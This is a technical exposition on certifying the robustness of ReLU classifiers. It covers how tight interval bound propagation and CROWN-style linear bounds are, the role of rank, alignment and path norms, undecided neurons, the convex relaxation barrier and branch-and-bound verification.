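Local bounds handle dead neurons and biases well. For ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), the local bound is 0 because the outer neuron is always off. In the network with 100 staggered neurons, for inputs between −50.5 and −48.5, 50 neurons are always on and their slopes cancel, 48 are always off, and two can be on or off. One of these two can add a slope between 0 and 1, and the other a slope between −1 and 0. The local bound is therefore 1, which is exact. Over the whole line, every neuron can be on or off, and the same reasoning gives a looser bound of 50.

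The advantage of local bounds shrinks as the region grows. Kuang and colleagues compare their results with local bounds by Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) for an MNIST network. At a radius of 1/256, the local bounds were similar to the global bound of 5.7 that Kuang and colleagues reached by penalizing the layer-norm product. At a radius of ½, the local bounds were about ten times larger. Xu and Sivaranjani's network was also specially trained, with a penalty on large slopes at the data.

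Part of that increase may reflect growth in the true Lipschitz constant, because a larger region can contain steeper points. But in the unregularized network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the estimated global constant was only 1.13 times the local one. If that is typical, a local bound on a small region helps mainly because it leaves fewer neurons undecided, and most of the bound's growth with the radius is slack.

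## Interval bounds on low-rank layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) adds up absolute weights at every linear layer, even where the true contributions have opposite signs and cancel. The slack in its bounds therefore depends on the signs of the weights, and a layer's rank and spectral norm give little information about those signs.

### Cancellation between signs

Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ that both equal x, and the output h₁ − 0.9h₂. The output is 0.1x, so for x between −1 and 1 the true range is [−0.1, 0.1]. IBP gives each hidden neuron the interval [−1, 1] and the output [−1.9, 1.9], so its tightness is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05.

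Mao and colleagues work out both boxes for a deep linear network with m layers. If the vector ε holds the radius of the input box in each coordinate, then

exact radius = |Wₘ⋯W₂W₁| ε,

IBP radius = |Wₘ|⋯|W₂||W₁| ε,

where the bars replace every entry of a matrix by its absolute value. Both boxes have the same centre. Each entry of the product Wₘ⋯W₁ is a sum over all paths from one input to one output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The exact box adds the paths first and takes the absolute value afterwards. IBP takes the absolute value of each path first, so the paths can no longer cancel.

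For two layers, IBP is exact on every input box if and only if, for each input j and output i, the nonzero products W₂[i,k]·W₁[k,j] over all hidden neurons k have the same sign, so none of them cancel. Layers with no negative weights satisfy this condition. So do diagonal layers, because they have at most one path between any input and any output.

For layers without zero entries, the condition is very restrictive. The contribution of hidden neuron k to entry (i, j) of W₂W₁ has the sign of W₂[i,k]W₁[k,j], and the bounds are exact only if this matches the sign of the entry. One row and one column of signs in W₂W₁ therefore determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d-by-d matrix are free. For d = 10, this is 19 out of 100, and a random sign pattern would satisfy the condition with probability 2⁻⁸¹.

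So exactness requires a rank-one sign pattern, which is different from a rank-one matrix. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has full rank, but a two-layer network can compute it with exact intervals because it is the square of a matrix with only positive entries. In the example with the output h₁ − 0.9h₂, both layers have rank one, but the interval is 19 times too wide.

### Random weights

At initialization the signs are random. With n hidden neurons and Gaussian weights of variance 1, the sum over paths between an input and an output has an average absolute value of about √(2n/π), since most of the terms cancel. Without cancellation, the sum is 2n/π on average. The ratio gives

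tightness ≈ √(2n/π) / (2n/π) = √(π/(2n)).

Mao and colleagues' exact formula for tightness at width n is √π·Γ((n+1)/2) / (n·Γ(n/2)), where Γ is the gamma function. It approaches √(π/(2n)) as n grows. At width 500, tightness is 0.056, so the interval box is about 18 times wider than the tightest possible box. Changing the variance of the weights doesn't affect tightness, because it scales both boxes equally.

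ReLUs set about half of the hidden neurons to zero, which leaves n/2 terms in each sum and raises tightness by a factor of √2, to 0.079 at width 500. Mao and colleagues proved this for wide networks and checked it in simulations on handwritten digits, where the factor was 1.417 for fully connected layers and 1.423 for convolutional ones.

Tightness falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove an upper bound that counts only every other junction between layers, which gives 0.056² ≈ 0.003 for five layers of width 500. The actual value is much lower. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) analyse random orthogonal layers of width n in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so for an input box of radius 1, the exact output box has a radius of about √(2n/π) at any depth, whereas IBP multiplies the radius by this factor at every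 layer. For five layers of width 500, the exact radius is about 18 and the IBP radius is about 1.8 million, so tightness is about 0.00001.

For these layers, the product of the layers' norms is exact and equals 1. The IBP boxes still grow, because IBP computes a new box after every layer, and the box around a rotated box is larger than the original. Krukowski and colleagues call this growth the wrapping effect, a term from numerical methods that enclose the solutions of differential equations.

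### Aligned layers of rank one

A rank-one layer has the form Wᵢ = σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and its absolute value is σᵢ|uᵢ||vᵢ|ᵀ. When one such layer follows another, the exact box contains the factor |v₂·u₁|, while the IBP box contains |v₂|·|u₁|, the inner product of the vectors' entrywise absolute values. If the layers are aligned, then v₂ = ±u₁ and both factors are 1, so the IBP box is exact whatever the direction of u₁.

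Partial alignment also limits how loose IBP can be. The inner product |v₂|·|u₁| of two unit vectors is at most 1, so each junction between rank-one layers loosens the IBP bound by a factor of at most 1/|v₂·u₁|, the factor by which it loosens the layer-norm product.

In the two-class limit of Ji and Telgarsky, the layers of a deep linear network become rank-one and aligned, so IBP tightness tends to 1. In the limit, the certified ℓ∞ radius equals the true ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary. Another classifier may still achieve a larger distance, because gradient descent maximizes the Euclidean margin rather than the ℓ∞ margin.

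Adding ReLUs and biases doesn't spoil this. With u₁ = v₂ = u and t = v₁·x, a network with one hidden layer computes, up to constant factors,

f(x) = Σₖ uₖ ReLU(uₖt + bₖ).

No term in this sum decreases as t rises. If uₖ is positive, the ReLU grows with t, and if uₖ is negative, the ReLU shrinks but has a negative weight. All terms therefore reach their maximum at the largest t and their minimum at the smallest t, so the worst case in IBP, with every neuron at its extreme, does occur. The same argument applies to each further aligned layer, so the interval is exact on every box, even when some neurons are undecided.

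For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x. On [−1, 1], IBP adds [0, 1] and [−1, 0] and returns the exact range, [−1, 1], although the layer-norm product is twice the Lipschitz constant. In ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, the layers also have rank one, but their weight vectors are perpendicular, and the IBP interval on [−1, 1] is twice as wide as the true range. The interval is much looser for the network with 100 staggered neurons and alternating signs. Where 99 of its neurons are on, the slope is 1 and the absolute weights sum to 99, so tightness on a small interval is 1/99.

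Interval bounds are exact for a network of aligned rank-one layers, but the network's output can only rise or only fall along one direction. It therefore separates two classes by a single flat boundary, as a linear classifier does. A ReLU network must have layers of higher rank or imperfect alignment to represent any other boundary.

### Rank takes the place of width

Mao and colleagues analyse higher ranks with two linear layers. The first, Uᵀ, compresses a d-dimensional input to k numbers, and the second, U, reconstructs it. U has k perpendicular columns of length 1 in random directions. The layers leave inputs in the span of these columns unchanged, but they enlarge boxes. For large d, the exact box grows by a factor of about √(2k/π) and the IBP box by 2k/π. These factors are 2.5 and 6.4 for k = 10, and 8 and 64 for k = 100. Their ratio follows the formula for random weights, with k in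 place of the width.

The hidden layer in that theorem has only k neurons. A low-rank layer in an ordinary network has many neurons, but their signals stay within a k-dimensional subspace. Mao and colleagues do not treat this case, but a short calculation gives the same ratio.

Suppose that every layer has rank k and k singular values equal to 1, that adjacent layers are aligned, and that the subspaces lie in independent random directions. One can then assign each neuron a vector with k entries, so that the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is the inner product of their vectors. Within a layer, the squared lengths of these vectors sum to k. Let a belong to an output, c to an input and bⱼ to hidden neuron j. Because the layers are aligned, the sum over all paths is

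Σⱼ (a·bⱼ)(bⱼ·c) = a·c,

whereas IBP uses Σⱼ |a·bⱼ||bⱼ·c|. Let q be the average absolute cosine of the angle between two random directions in k dimensions. On average, the true sum has size ‖a‖‖c‖q and the IBP sum is ‖a‖‖c‖q²k. Each junction therefore contributes a factor of 1/(kq), and for m layers

tightness = (1/(kq))^(m−1) ≈ (π/(2k))^((m−1)/2).

The number of neurons has dropped out. Here tightness is the ratio of the average radii, as in the formula for random weights.

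| Rank k | √(π/(2k)) | Tightness, two layers | Tightness, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00097 |
| 500 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.00001 |

The last two columns use the exact value of q. For rank 10, the square-root approximation gives 0.40 for two layers and 0.025 for five, which is close enough. It fails for very small ranks, giving 1.25 at rank one, although tightness cannot exceed 1. The exact formula correctly gives 1 for rank one, as derived above for aligned layers, and matches the result of Krukowski and colleagues for 500 orthogonal directions.

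Low rank makes interval bounds much tighter if the layers are also aligned. Compared with random layers of width 500, rank 10 improves tightness about 7-fold for two layers and about 2,300-fold for five. But the five-layer box is still about 45 times too wide.

This applies to ordinary ten-class classification, because no layer of an exactly balanced deep linear network can have a higher rank than the last one, which has ten rows. The product of the layer norms is exact for such a network at any depth, but IBP is off by a factor of about 45 at five layers if the ten singular values are about equal and the hidden subspaces have random directions.

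### Rotating the hidden neurons

The assumption of random directions matters because a box's sides are parallel to the neuron axes, while ranks, singular values and spectral norms do not depend on those axes. If R is a rotation of the hidden layer, replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ does not change the function a linear network computes, and both layers keep their singular values, balance and alignment. Only the signs and sizes of the individual weights change, and the IBP box changes with them.

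In the smallest example, two linear layers compute the two-dimensional identity. If both layers are the identity, IBP is exact. If the first rotates the plane by 45° and the second rotates it back, every weight has absolute value 1/√2, so each layer multiplies the IBP radius by √2. An input radius of 1 then gives an output radius of 2, while the exact output radius is 1, so tightness is ½. With 64 neurons, an orthogonal matrix with entries ±1/8, followed by its inverse, lowers tightness to 1/64. The product of the layers' spectral norms is 1 in every case.

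Gradient flow on a linear network doesn't favour any of these rotations. If the hidden layer is rotated at the start, the gradients rotate with it, and training reaches a rotated solution. Independent Gaussian initial weights are equally likely in every rotation, so the trained weights are too. The preference for low rank can reduce the number of directions that carry the signal, but it cannot align them with the neuron axes, where fewer paths would cancel.

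This symmetry argument does not cover ReLU networks, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the function. Training can therefore favour particular axes. With two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), in opposite classes, every neuron at a KKT point of the margin problem lines up with one of the inputs. The resulting network, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), has one path per input, so its interval bounds are exact.

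That depends on how the data lie, however. Rotate the two inputs by 45°, to (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the neurons follow:

f(x) = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) − ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2).

Near the point (1, 0), both neurons are active and the two contributions of x₁ cancel. The exact radius is √2 times the input radius and the IBP radius is 2√2 times the input radius, so tightness falls from 1 to ½. The weight norms, the margin and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant are the same for both networks.

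Adam scales each weight separately, so its training path depends on the axes even in linear networks. But this does not by itself show that Adam tends to find weights without cancellation.

### The sum over paths

For an input box with radius 1 in every coordinate, the IBP radii of all outputs of a linear network add up to

1ᵀ|Wₘ|⋯|W₂||W₁|1,

where 1 stands for a vector of ones. This is the sum, over all paths from any input to any output, of the absolute product of the weights along the path. It is known as the 1-path-norm. In a ReLU network, the total IBP radius for a box of radius ε is at most ε times the path norm, because a ReLU never widens an interval. It can be much smaller when many neurons are off throughout the box.

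The path norm is therefore both a limit on interval bounds and a Lipschitz certificate. *Hidden Synergy* (2024), which uses the path norm as a training penalty, cites a theorem that it bounds the Lipschitz constant with the ℓ∞ norm on inputs and the ℓ1 norm on outputs. This bound is never larger than the product of the layers' norms for the same choice of norms, and in practice it is often much smaller.

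Suppose one input feeds two hidden neurons with weights 10 and 0.1, and their outgoing weights are 0.1 and 10. The product of the weights along each path is 1, so the path norm is 2. The layer norms are the largest absolute row sums, 10 and 10.1, and their product is 101. The path norm is smaller because the product of norms multiplies the large weights of the two layers together, although they belong to different neurons.

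Rescaling a neuron in a ReLU network changes neither the path norm nor the IBP output, because the product of the weights along each path through the neuron stays the same. The balance that gradient flow preserves helps with the layer-norm product but does not tighten interval bounds.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extend path norms to ReLU networks with biases, skip connections and max pooling. The extended norms are still invariant under rescaling, and for fully connected networks they are sharper than products of layer norms. The paper uses them to bound generalization error and evaluates those bounds for residual networks on ImageNet. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, bound how much the output changes when the weights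 change, for instance through pruning or rounding. This bound is Lipschitz in the weights and does not certify anything about changes to the input.

Implicit regularization limits the path norm of a network with one hidden layer. For a single output, the path norm is Σₖ|aₖ|‖wₖ‖₁, where wₖ is the vector of input weights of hidden neuron k and aₖ is its output weight. Gradient descent tends to keep a similar sum, Σₖ|aₖ|‖wₖ‖₂, small. The ℓ1 norm of a vector with d entries is at most √d times its Euclidean norm, so for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the path norm is at most 28 times the second sum. This limits the size of the IBP box but doesn't make the box tight, as the |x| network shows.

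### Measured tightness without interval training

Computing the exact output box of a ReLU network usually takes too much computation. Mao and colleagues therefore measure a local tightness, which compares how fast the exact box and the interval-bound box start to grow as the input box expands around a given input. If the input box is small enough, no neuron switches on or off, so one can delete the neurons that are off and use the formulas for linear networks. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, local tightness differed from exact tightness by at most 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

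They report figures for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, which uses no interval bounds:

| Perturbation radius in training | Accuracy | Tightness | Slack factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | about 140 |

On the same architecture, COLT, a certified training method that uses more precise bounds than intervals, reached tightness values of 0.009 and 0.057. The formula for aligned linear layers gives a tightness of 0.058 for four layers of rank 10. The adversarially trained networks are 8 to 58 times looser than this, although the comparison is rough because they have ReLUs and convolutions. Any low-rank structure they have did not bring their interval bounds close to exact.

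These networks were adversarially trained, which could have changed the tightness in either direction. In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with perturbation radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 and found that adversarial training barely influenced tightness. The smallest radius is about 1/400 of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so training at that radius is practically plain training. This suggests that ordinary training leaves tightness about as low as adversarial training does. The paper plots these results but gives no number for plain training.

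Krukowski and colleagues compared certificates from IBP and affine arithmetic on conventionally trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Affine arithmetic tracks linear relations between neurons and is exact for linear layers. Around points near the decision boundary, IBP soon gave class probability ranges from 0 to 1, while affine arithmetic still gave useful ranges. Both methods give proven upper bounds, so the whole gap between them is slack in IBP. These results are also plotted, on a logarithmic scale, and show probabilities after the final softmax, so they don't give a tightness value to compare with 0.001.

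Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) likewise state in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for naturally trained networks, verifiers can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail. The evidence on plain training therefore consistently shows that interval bounds are very loose, but it doesn't establish whether the typical slack factor is a hundred or many thousands.

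A network with low tightness may still be certifiable with a stronger verifier than IBP. In one setting of *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, networks with higher certified accuracy consistently had lower tightness, and the best had a tightness near 0.

### What interval analysis can prove at all

If no weights allowed tight intervals, it would be pointless to ask whether gradient descent finds them. Two theorems show where the limit lies.

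Mirman and colleagues consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the outer two in the negative class and the middle one in the positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the best possible classifier is robust around each point for every radius below 1. Some networks with one hidden layer achieve this, but there is no ReLU network for which IBP can prove it for every radius below 1.

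This is because such a classifier has to cross zero exactly at −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network takes the same value at several points, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around those points has an IBP output that contains this value. So for some interval strictly between −1 and 1, the IBP output includes 0 even though the true output is positive, and the proof fails for some radius below 1. The theorem does not determine how close to 1 that radius is.

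The limit is much stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes and scores of 1 and −1. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot prove any such network robust once there are 2/α + 5 points, rounded up. That is 9 points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for a radius of 0.1.

Cancellation is again the cause. On a line, a ReLU that is active at one point stays active all the way to one end. The function has to turn at every point, which requires new neurons whose slopes alternate in sign to keep the function from growing too large. With k points, the absolute slopes active at one of the two ends add up to more than about k − 5. The function stays between moderate values, but the IBP interval at that end grows with the number of points.

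Deeper networks can avoid this accumulation. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function on a bounded closed region and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP output for every box is within δ of the function's true range on that box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a broad class of other activation functions.

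The proof cuts the function into horizontal slices and builds each slice from local bumps. The network clips each slice's output to a small fixed range, so no slice can contribute more slack than its height. For a given box, at most four slices contribute slack, two at the lower end of the output and two at the upper end. This repeated clipping keeps absolute weights from accumulating as they do with one hidden layer.

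The two theorems are compatible. The function 1 − |x| classifies the three points correctly and is at least 0.01 on [−0.99, 0.99]. With a tolerance of 0.005, Baader and colleagues' theorem gives a network for which IBP proves robustness around the middle point at radius 0.99. Mirman and colleagues show that there is no single network for which the proof works at every radius up to 1.

The tightness of interval bounds thus depends mostly on how a network computes its function. For example, the ramp that equals 1 below zero, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there can be written as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) or as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). On [0, 2], IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first version and the exact range [0, 1] for the second. Baader and colleagues give a similar pair. When different weights compute the same function, which ones gradient descent reaches depends on their norm and on where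 training started, and neither of these measures how much the contributions of different paths through the network cancel.

Baader and colleagues conclude from their theorem that for any network with good accuracy, another exists that is about equally accurate and that IBP can certify about as well as an exact verifier can certify the original. If training doesn't find it, they conclude, either the network was too small or the optimizer failed. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of this second network. Its proof places the bumps on a grid, and a grid with a spacing of 0.1 over 784 pixel values has more than 10⁸⁰⁰ points. There is also unlikely to be a fast, general way to convert the first network into the second, since Mirman and colleagues report from earlier work that translating arbitrary networks into a form that interval analysis can handle is NP-hard.

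## Linear bound propagation and undecided ReLU neurons

Unlike interval bounds, linear bound propagation lets positive and negative contributions cancel across layers. The remaining slack comes from undecided neurons, which the bounds allow to be either on or off. The certificate's tightness therefore depends on how many undecided neurons remain after training and how much slack each one adds.

### From the output back to the input

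CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, works backward from the output, replacing each undecided neuron with its upper or lower line. Each step gives a linear bound with new weights, and the signs of these weights determine which lines CROWN uses in the preceding layer.

For an upper bound on one output f(x), repeating this step down to the input gives

f(x) ≤ Ax + c, with A = w Dₖ₋₁Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ D₁W₁,

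where w is the output's row of weights in the last layer, each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of slopes, and c collects the biases and the heights of the upper lines. The slope is 1 for a neuron that is always on and 0 for one that is always off.

The last step is to find the worst case over the input set. Over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε in every coordinate, the largest value of Ax + c is Ax₀ + c + ε‖A‖₁. Over a Euclidean ball, ‖A‖₂ replaces ‖A‖₁.

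CROWN uses the same procedure to compute the pre-activation intervals [l, u], which determine the lines. The first layer's intervals are exact. CROWN then bounds each second-layer neuron as if it were an output, and continues layer by layer. To certify a decision, it can subtract the last-layer rows of two classes and bound the difference in their scores directly. The slopes depend on the radius, so CROWN finds the largest certified radius by binary search.

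Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Weng and colleagues' bound on the local Lipschitz constant. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified ℓ∞ radius against a randomly chosen incorrect class was 0.00169 with CROWN and 0.00008 with the Lipschitz bound. CROWN's radius is about 21 times as large, but it is less than half the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

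### No slack without undecided neurons

In a linear network, every Dᵢ is the identity, so A is a row of the product Wₖ⋯W₁. The certified radius of the output is ε‖A‖₁, which equals the true radius because CROWN multiplies all the matrices before taking absolute values. This holds at any rank and for any alignment or rotation of the hidden neurons, including in the network of five random orthogonal layers for which the IBP box is about 100,000 times too wide. CROWN's bound therefore has no slack from sign cancellation that low rank could reduce.

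The same holds for a ReLU network wherever all neurons are decided, because each Dᵢ then contains only ones and zeros. For example, on [−1, 1] the network

ReLU(x + 2) − 0.9·ReLU(x + 2)

has two neurons that are always on, and its outputs fill [0.1, 0.3]. CROWN returns this range, while IBP returns [−1.7, 2.1], which is 19 times too wide.

If no pre-activation is exactly zero at the input, all neurons are decided at small enough radii, and CROWN is exact. But IBP can be very loose even on arbitrarily small boxes, as the local tightness values of Mao and colleagues show.

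### What an undecided neuron costs

Without the biases, the example becomes ReLU(x) − 0.9·ReLU(x) = 0.1·ReLU(x), which has the range [0, 0.1] on [−1, 1]. Both neurons are now undecided. For the upper bound, CROWN uses the upper line (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and the lower line x for the second. This gives 0.5 − 0.4x, which reaches 0.9 at x = −1. The lower bound is −1, so the certified range is again 19 times as wide as the true range, no better than IBP's. The first weight matrix has rank one in both versions of the network.

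For a network with one hidden layer, it is possible to limit this slack. Let wₖ be the incoming and aₖ the outgoing weights of neuron k. On a box of radius ε, the pre-activation interval of neuron k has width 2ε‖wₖ‖₁. CROWN's lines are then never further than ε‖wₖ‖₁ from the ReLU, so the certified maximum exceeds the true one by at most

ε · Σ |aₖ|‖wₖ‖₁, summed over the undecided neurons.

This slack is ε times the part of the path norm that runs through undecided neurons. A bias toward small norms limits the path norm and therefore the slack. If the path norm is 50 and a tenth of it runs through undecided neurons, the bound at ε = 0.01 is at most 0.05 too high, which is small compared with a score of 1.

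A large parameter margin also rules out cancelling pairs like the one in the example, at least with one hidden layer. At a KKT point of the margin problem, wₖ equals aₖ times a vector that depends only on which of the lowest-scoring training points turn the neuron on. Two neurons that are on at the same such points therefore have incoming weights a₁v and a₂v, with the same vector v. If a₁ and a₂ had opposite signs, these weights would point in opposite directions, so the neurons could not both be on at the same point. If the signs are equal, nothing cancels, and the pair loosens the bound no more than one merged neuron would. Neurons that share most but not all of these points can still cancel.

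### How many neurons training leaves undecided

A first-layer neuron is undecided on a box of radius ε around x exactly when

|w·x + b| < ε‖w‖₁.

Whether a neuron is undecided depends on how far the input lies from the points where the neuron switches. Scaling w and b together does not change this distance, so smaller weights alone do not reduce the number of undecided neurons.

Whether a neuron is undecided also depends on how it spreads its weight over the inputs. Suppose an MNIST image is at Euclidean distance 1 from the points where a neuron switches. If the neuron weights all 784 pixels equally, ‖w‖₁ is 28 times ‖w‖₂, and the neuron becomes undecided once ε exceeds 1/28 ≈ 0.036. If it weights only 16 pixels, all equally, it stays decided up to ε = 0.25. Gradient descent favours a small Euclidean norm, which doesn't encourage sparse weights.

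Training towards a large margin can place a switching point exactly on a training input. With the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in opposite classes, the maximum-margin network is ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). At (0, 1), the pre-activation of the first neuron is zero, so the neuron is undecided at every positive radius. This does not loosen the certificate here, because the upper line meets the ReLU at the worst-case input. CROWN certifies the decision up to ε = ½, the true distance to the boundary. The number of undecided neurons is therefore only a rough guide to the slack.

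In deeper layers, a neuron can be undecided even though it never switches between on and off, because its computed interval is too wide. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of undecided neurons in the third layer of MNIST networks by up to 128.5%. The overestimate fell to at most 36.8% with a version that lets contributions cancel through neurons that are always on.

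Xiao and colleagues wanted networks that an exact verifier can check in a reasonable time. Their verifier uses mixed-integer programming with one binary variable for each undecided neuron, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons. They started from a small convolutional MNIST network, adversarially trained at ε = 0.1. Even with an hour per image, the verifier proved robustness for only 19 of 100 images. After they added an ℓ1 penalty on the weights and deleted tiny weights, it proved robustness for 89% of the full test set with two minutes per image. They note that adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations favours sparse weights by itself, though not strongly enough.

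They then added a penalty for undecided neurons to the training loss. For a neuron with bounds l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l).

The penalty is close to −1 when the neuron is clearly on or off and rises towards 1 when the interval extends far on both sides of zero. With a large weight on it, the network had 16% as many undecided neurons as one trained in the same way without the penalty. Verification was 65 times faster, and test accuracy was one percentage point lower.

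On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the penalty affected true robustness and provability in opposite directions:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | 50.7% | 40.5% |
| Under attack | 31.3% | 26.8% |
| Proved within two minutes | 7.1% | 20.3% |

The attack results are an upper limit on true robustness, and this limit fell. The network was still easier to certify, and the share of images with a proof nearly tripled.

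These comparisons are between adversarially trained networks, so the 16% figure does not measure the fraction of neurons that plain training leaves undecided. The results of Salman and colleagues below include verification times for networks trained with different methods, which provide indirect evidence of that fraction.

### Whether low rank makes neurons switch together

If a layer has rank one and no biases, all its neurons switch at the same inputs, so around any given input either all of them are undecided or none are. This changes how the number of undecided neurons varies from input to input, but not its average. Suppose each of 100 neurons is undecided for 10% of inputs. If they switch independently, nearly every input has around ten undecided neurons, and the chance of having none is about 0.003%. If they all switch together, 90% of inputs have none and the rest have 100.

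With higher rank, the effect weakens quickly. In a layer of rank r with n neurons, the pre-activations move within r dimensions, and the n switching boundaries divide that space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ⋯ + C(n, r)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For 100 neurons, this limit is 5,051 on/off patterns at rank 2 and about 2·10¹³ at rank 10, compared with 10³⁰ without any restriction. At rank 10, two neurons with random directions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.26, so the state of one reveals little about the state of the other.

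Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that networks that learn low-dimensional representations have a lower density of linear regions over the data distribution. Fewer neurons should then switch within a small ball around an input, but a low density is also compatible with many undecided neurons, because neurons that switch at the same place create only one boundary between regions.

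CROWN relaxes each neuron separately, so correlated switching doesn't tighten its bounds. In the example ReLU(x) − 0.9·ReLU(x), the two neurons always have the same value, but CROWN's upper bound of 0.9 comes from using 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

A better choice of lines improves the bound only up to a point. For a single undecided neuron with pre-activation y and output h, the tightest convex description is the triangle

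h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

Applying all three inequalities to every undecided neuron turns the certificate into a linear program. In the example, it gives [−0.45, 0.5], which is half as wide as CROWN's range but still 9.5 times as wide as the true range, because no constraint requires the two neurons to be equal.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that no method of this type can do better than the linear program, provided the intervals for all hidden neurons also come from linear programs. The limit applies to CROWN and to the method of Weng and colleagues, as well as to a group of methods that had seemed different because they solve a dual problem.

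To find out how much this limit matters, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for whole networks, with one or more for every neuron and image. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives their upper bounds on the error of an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. An image counts as an error if some perturbation within the radius can cause a misclassification. The exact verifier had a limit of one hour per image, and its result is given as a range where it ran out of time. The greedy method is a faster linear relaxation by Wong and Kolter.

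| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Exact verifier | Linear program | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Plain | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Plain | 0.05 | 53.4–94.0% | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.1–11.4% | 23.3% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 36.3% | 37.5% | 41.7% |

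For the plainly trained network at radius 0.02, about half or more of the linear program's error bound is slack. At radius 0.05, the main problem is the network's lack of robustness. Perturbations can make it misclassify at least 53% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 47%. For the network with certified training, which used the greedy relaxation in its loss, both relaxations give bounds close to the exact error.

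The exact verifier's results also suggest how training affects undecided neurons. With plain training, the verifier left 28% of the images unresolved at radius 0.03 and 41% at radius 0.05. With adversarial training at radius 0.05, it left 5% unresolved, and with certified training it resolved every image, even at larger radii. Fewer undecided neurons would explain this pattern, although the time the verifier needs also depends on other properties, such as weight sparsity.

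Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest successful attacks, on ten images per dataset. For plainly or adversarially trained MNIST networks, the attacks were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. The factor was below 1.5 for certified MNIST networks, and between 1.5 and 2 on CIFAR-10 for all types of training. Since an attack may miss the nearest adversarial input, these factors are upper limits on the slack. Weng and colleagues found factors of 2 to 3 for their own bounds, on networks small enough to compute the exact distances.

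These factors are far smaller than the estimated 40 for the product of layer norms on a convolutional classifier, or the several hundred or more for interval bounds. But Salman and colleagues report similar gaps for randomly initialized networks, so in these experiments, at least, the biases of ordinary training did not make the single-neuron relaxation clearly tighter.

### Joint constraints and branching

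*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit while still treating each neuron separately. It relaxes each ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs, not just of their weighted sum. The resulting fast propagation method verified more than the best possible method within the limit. It would not help in the example above, where each neuron has only one input.

A constraint that covers several neurons can remove the slack in that example. The two neurons are always equal, and adding this equality to the linear program gives the exact range. Finding such constraints in general takes more work. A set of 100 undecided neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a constraint on g neurons may have to allow for up to 2ᵍ activation patterns. Verifiers therefore add only some of the possible constraints.

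Branch and bound instead splits the problem into cases. It picks an undecided neuron, assumes in one case that it is on and in the other that it is off, and computes new bounds for each. A case is finished when its bounds prove the decision safe. Otherwise, the verifier splits the case on another neuron. It stops when it has proved all cases, found a counterexample or run out of time. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, no relaxation remains, so the method is exact given enough time.

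In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every split neuron, so 30 undecided neurons can lead to about a billion cases. With good bounds, the verifier can finish most cases early, but larger networks remain harder to verify. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues on MNIST at ε = 0.3, a larger network resisted attacks on 93% of images and a smaller one on 92%, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60% of images with the larger network, compared with 81% with the smaller one.

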